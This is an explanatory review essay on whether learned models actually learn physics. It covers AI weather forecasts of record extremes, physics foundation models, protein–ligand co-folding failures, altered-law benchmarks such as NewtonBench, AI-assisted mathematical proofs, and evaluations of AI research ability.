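Researchers disagree about how well learned models handle record-breaking weather, and few studies have tested this. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) reviewed 73 studies and found only a handful that dealt with records explicitly. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three learned models with the European centre's main physics-based forecast. The learned models underestimated how often places would break their records and by how much, and the errors were larger when records were broken by wider margins. Zhang's group took this as a sign that such models have limited ability to extrapolate.

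Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, object that a perfect forecaster could produce the same pattern. Suppose the temperature five days from now is equally likely to be 38, 40 or 42 degrees, and the record is 41. A network trained to minimise squared error should predict the average, 40. Whenever the record is broken, that forecast is 2 degrees too low, even though nobody could have made a better one. Selecting more extreme outcomes makes the apparent error larger. It is fairer to test whether a forecast gives the right probability of breaking the record, which here is one in three.

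One test compared four learned models, each of which produces many possible forecasts, with the European physics-based ensemble on record temperatures and winds over land in 2022. The score counted both false alarms and missed records. Two days ahead, the learned models scored 18 to 34% better than the European ensemble for heat records and 34 to 41% better for cold records. For wind, three of the four scored better and the smallest model scored 29% worse. The advantages shrank at longer lead times.

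For heat far beyond the old record, the advantage grew to between 55 and 62%, but only 28 readings were that extreme, and some probably came from the same heatwave. The physics-based ensemble also predicted such heat about eight times too often, so most of the learned models' advantage came from fewer false alarms. On those 28 readings, the full forecasts of one learned model, WeatherNext 2, were 18% worse than the physics-based ones. The results for extreme cold are stronger evidence, because all four learned models did better on the cold records that actually occurred.

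The results also depend on the reference data. Van Velthoven's group first checked the forecasts against ERA5, the reconstruction on which most of these models trained. When they used the European centre's operational data instead, three of the four learned models generally lost their advantage for heat just above the old record. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports a similar sensitivity, but also that learned models fine-tuned on operational data strongly outperformed the physics-based ensemble when checked against weather station measurements. This result doesn't rule out limits on extrapolation, because a local record is often ordinary weather somewhere else, and a model can predict it by applying what it learned from other places (translocation).

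Learned models have most often fallen short on wind. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared models on 178 tropical cyclones. FGN, a DeepMind model that uses the same method as the hurricane model, forecast position better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the storms they could score from 2025. Its peak winds were still too weak, but once the researchers corrected for this general weakness, the relationship between its winds and pressures was much like that in the operational data. FGN's training scores each variable at each place separately, so it didn't directly reward getting this relationship right.

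DeepMind's hurricane model largely overcame the weak winds without any equation for them. Alet's group added the small database of measured storms to the training data, which they present as a way around the scarcity of extreme events. The result gives some support to Sutton's view, but it also depended on decades of work by the experts who compiled the database.

### One network for many kinds of physics

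Few fields have close to 20 terabytes of data on their own problems. A possible solution is to train one large network on many kinds of physics and then adapt it to a new problem with a few examples, as companies do with language models. Such networks are called physics foundation models.

McCabe, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Walrus*, trained a transformer on simulations of 19 kinds of system, including plasmas, sound waves, exploding stars and ordinary fluids. It takes a few recent states of a system and predicts the next. After further training on new problems, it forecast them more accurately than earlier foundation models did, over both short and long periods. Wiesner, Wessling and Baek (2025), in *Towards a Physics Foundation Model*, trained their General Physics Transformer on 1.8 terabytes of simulations. The network is not given the equations that apply to a system and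 has to infer them from its recent states. It gave plausible forecasts for some systems absent from its training.

These networks still have some built-in structure. The General Physics Transformer, for example, computes how fast the state is changing, then uses a conventional numerical method to move the state forward. The networks' data also come from solvers written by people who already knew the equations. The networks could therefore save a great deal of work on new simulations, but their success doesn't show that a learner could have found the physics of those systems from measurements.

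In *Physics Steering*, Fear, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (2025) looked for physical concepts inside Walrus. They recorded the network's internal numbers while it processed flows with some feature, such as vortices, and flows without it, then subtracted the second set from the first. Adding the difference to the network's internal numbers during a new forecast could make the feature appear in the predicted flow, and subtracting the difference could remove it.

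An intervention like this is better evidence than a linear probe because it shows that Walrus's representation of vortices affects its forecasts. But a vortex is a visible pattern, and a network could represent it well without representing the balance of momentum that governs it.

### A molecule that stays where it was

Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein. Models such as AlphaFold 3 jointly predict the positions of all the atoms in the protein and the smaller molecule, or ligand. When researchers specify the pocket, AlphaFold 3 places the ligand correctly in more than 93% of cases on a standard benchmark, compared with about 60% for AutoDock Vina, a conventional physics-based program.

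In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested what these models predict when the pocket no longer suits the ligand. One test used CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Positively charged parts of the pocket hold ATP's negatively charged tail in place. The researchers changed all 11 amino acids whose side chains touch ATP, in three different ways, and gave the altered proteins to four models. They also ran physics-based simulations to estimate how likely ATP was to stay in each pocket.

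| New amino acids in the pocket | Chance that ATP is bound, in simulation | Predictions of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| None (natural protein) | 0.61 | All place ATP in the pocket |
| The smallest kind | 0.42 | All keep it there |
| A bulky kind that fills the pocket | 0.00 | Two keep it fully inside, and the others stay biased towards the pocket |
| Kinds with opposite properties | 0.00 | ATP stays in the original pocket |

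Masters's group counts all three changes against the models, but its own simulations suggest that ATP would often still bind after the first. The protein's backbone continues to hold ATP, and nothing blocks its entry. The models clearly fail on the other two changes, and in several of those predictions atoms overlapped, which is physically impossible.

The group then repeated the three changes on 285 other complexes with AlphaFold 3. In more than half of the cases it had originally predicted correctly, AlphaFold 3 kept the ligand in the same position. Even among predictions with confidence scores above 80, between 42% and 52% still had the ligand in its natural position after the change.

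A likely reason is that these models also receive the sequences of related natural proteins. After 11 amino acids are changed, a database search still returns the same relatives, all with the pocket intact. The models' predictions therefore reflect the protein family more than the altered protein. In this respect, the models resemble the orbit network that fitted ellipses.

The models did respond to some changes. When the researchers attached small chemical groups to a sugar molecule so that it could no longer bind, Chai-1 moved it out of the pocket after the first group, while AlphaFold 3 moved it gradually. A built-in rule against overlapping atoms would have prevented the impossible structures, but it wouldn't have determined where the ligand should go, just as exact conservation of heat doesn't determine the right flux.

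Other tests have found similar problems. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (2026) altered between 5% and 70% of the amino acids in 200 proteins, choosing the most disruptive replacements, and reports that the predicted structures changed too little. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) compared predictions with measured structures and found that AlphaFold 3 and a newer model, Boltz-2, had limited accuracy for single amino-acid changes that strongly disturb a protein.

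Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, studied the whole range of shapes that Boltz-2 can produce. The model turns random noise into a structure step by step, and each run gives one shape, so finding a shape that appears once in a million runs would take about a million runs. Hasyim's method changes the noise partway through a run, keeps or rejects the new shape by a rule that favours rare ones, and then corrects for this bias. The shapes that Boltz-2 produced reflected real protein motions, but they were too often close to the crystal structures in its training data. Hasyim concludes that the model has both learned physics and memorised examples, which fits the mixed results of the other tests.

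### Language models have read the theory

The PARC group doubted that statistical methods could "independently acquire" a deep understanding of scientific problems. Language models make this claim harder to test. They learn statistically, by predicting the next word, and nobody has to build in Newton's laws, but their training text contains those laws, along with derivations, worked examples and arguments about them. A language model that explains an orbit correctly may be repeating an understanding that people reached centuries ago. Gemini may likewise have relied on existing human understanding when it helped to find the law for rubber.

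Unlike a fitted curve, a language model can also act as an agent. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* distinguishes agents from predictive models, for which people supply the problem, variables, data and measure of success. An agent can search the literature, write and run code, detect an error and change its plan. One early example, Coscientist, connected a language model to laboratory equipment and used it to design and carry out chemical experiments. Although nobody built physics into such an agent, it can build a hybrid model by writing down a conservation law and fitting the remaining constants with a conventional program, then test the result on new data.

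One way to test whether a model can discover a law rather than recall it is to alter the law. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) does this in 324 tasks across 12 areas of physics. For example, gravity might be inversely proportional to distance to the power 1.5 instead of distance squared. The model can't look up the answer. It has to choose the settings for simulated experiments and propose a formula from the results.

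The best models of 2025 recovered many of the altered laws, so they could do more than recite laws they had memorized. Their success rate fell as the systems became more complicated, and even a little measurement noise reduced it sharply. Being able to run code helped the weaker models but could hurt the stronger ones, which tended to settle on a formula too early and concentrate on fitting it. These results are limited evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. The test is also easier than real discovery in that an altered law still uses familiar quantities such as mass and distance.

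Another approach is to limit what the model has read. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on texts up to 1911 and testing whether it can arrive at general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915. If it did, that would be strong evidence against the PARC claim, provided no later text had slipped in. A failure would be harder to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than a modern language model trains on, and the model might fail only because it had too little to learn from.

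### Proofs, experiments and open-ended research

Mathematics offers the clearest evidence that these systems can go beyond what people already knew. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was proved with AI in November 2026. djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. AI wasn't only good at finding counterexamples, which made up about a fifth of its results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of recent human results.

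No training set contained these proofs, which is evidence that statistical learning can do more than recombine its examples. They are less direct evidence about physics, because a mathematician can check a proof without measuring anything. As in Go, more computation produces more attempts, and a reliable check shows which ones succeeded. But testing a proposed law for an unfamiliar material requires an experiment, which may be slow, noisy or impossible.

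Choosing experiments well is therefore an important part of the comparison. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate coding agent, the same in every case, ran the experiments. Opus 5.5 used experimental computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each problem by any of 24 recruited experts. Fitting a curve to given data doesn't require deciding what to measure next, so this ability lies well outside statistical learning as the PARC group described it. However, the experiments ran entirely on computers, in a field that the model's training text covers thoroughly.

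General-purpose learners show more weaknesses in open-ended work. Epoch AI (November 2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six recent models tasks from its own research on AI. None met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. The PARC group's first complaint was that statistical methods can rarely judge whether a fit is sound. The best general-purpose learners still judge their own results poorly when no proof checker or simulator can check them.
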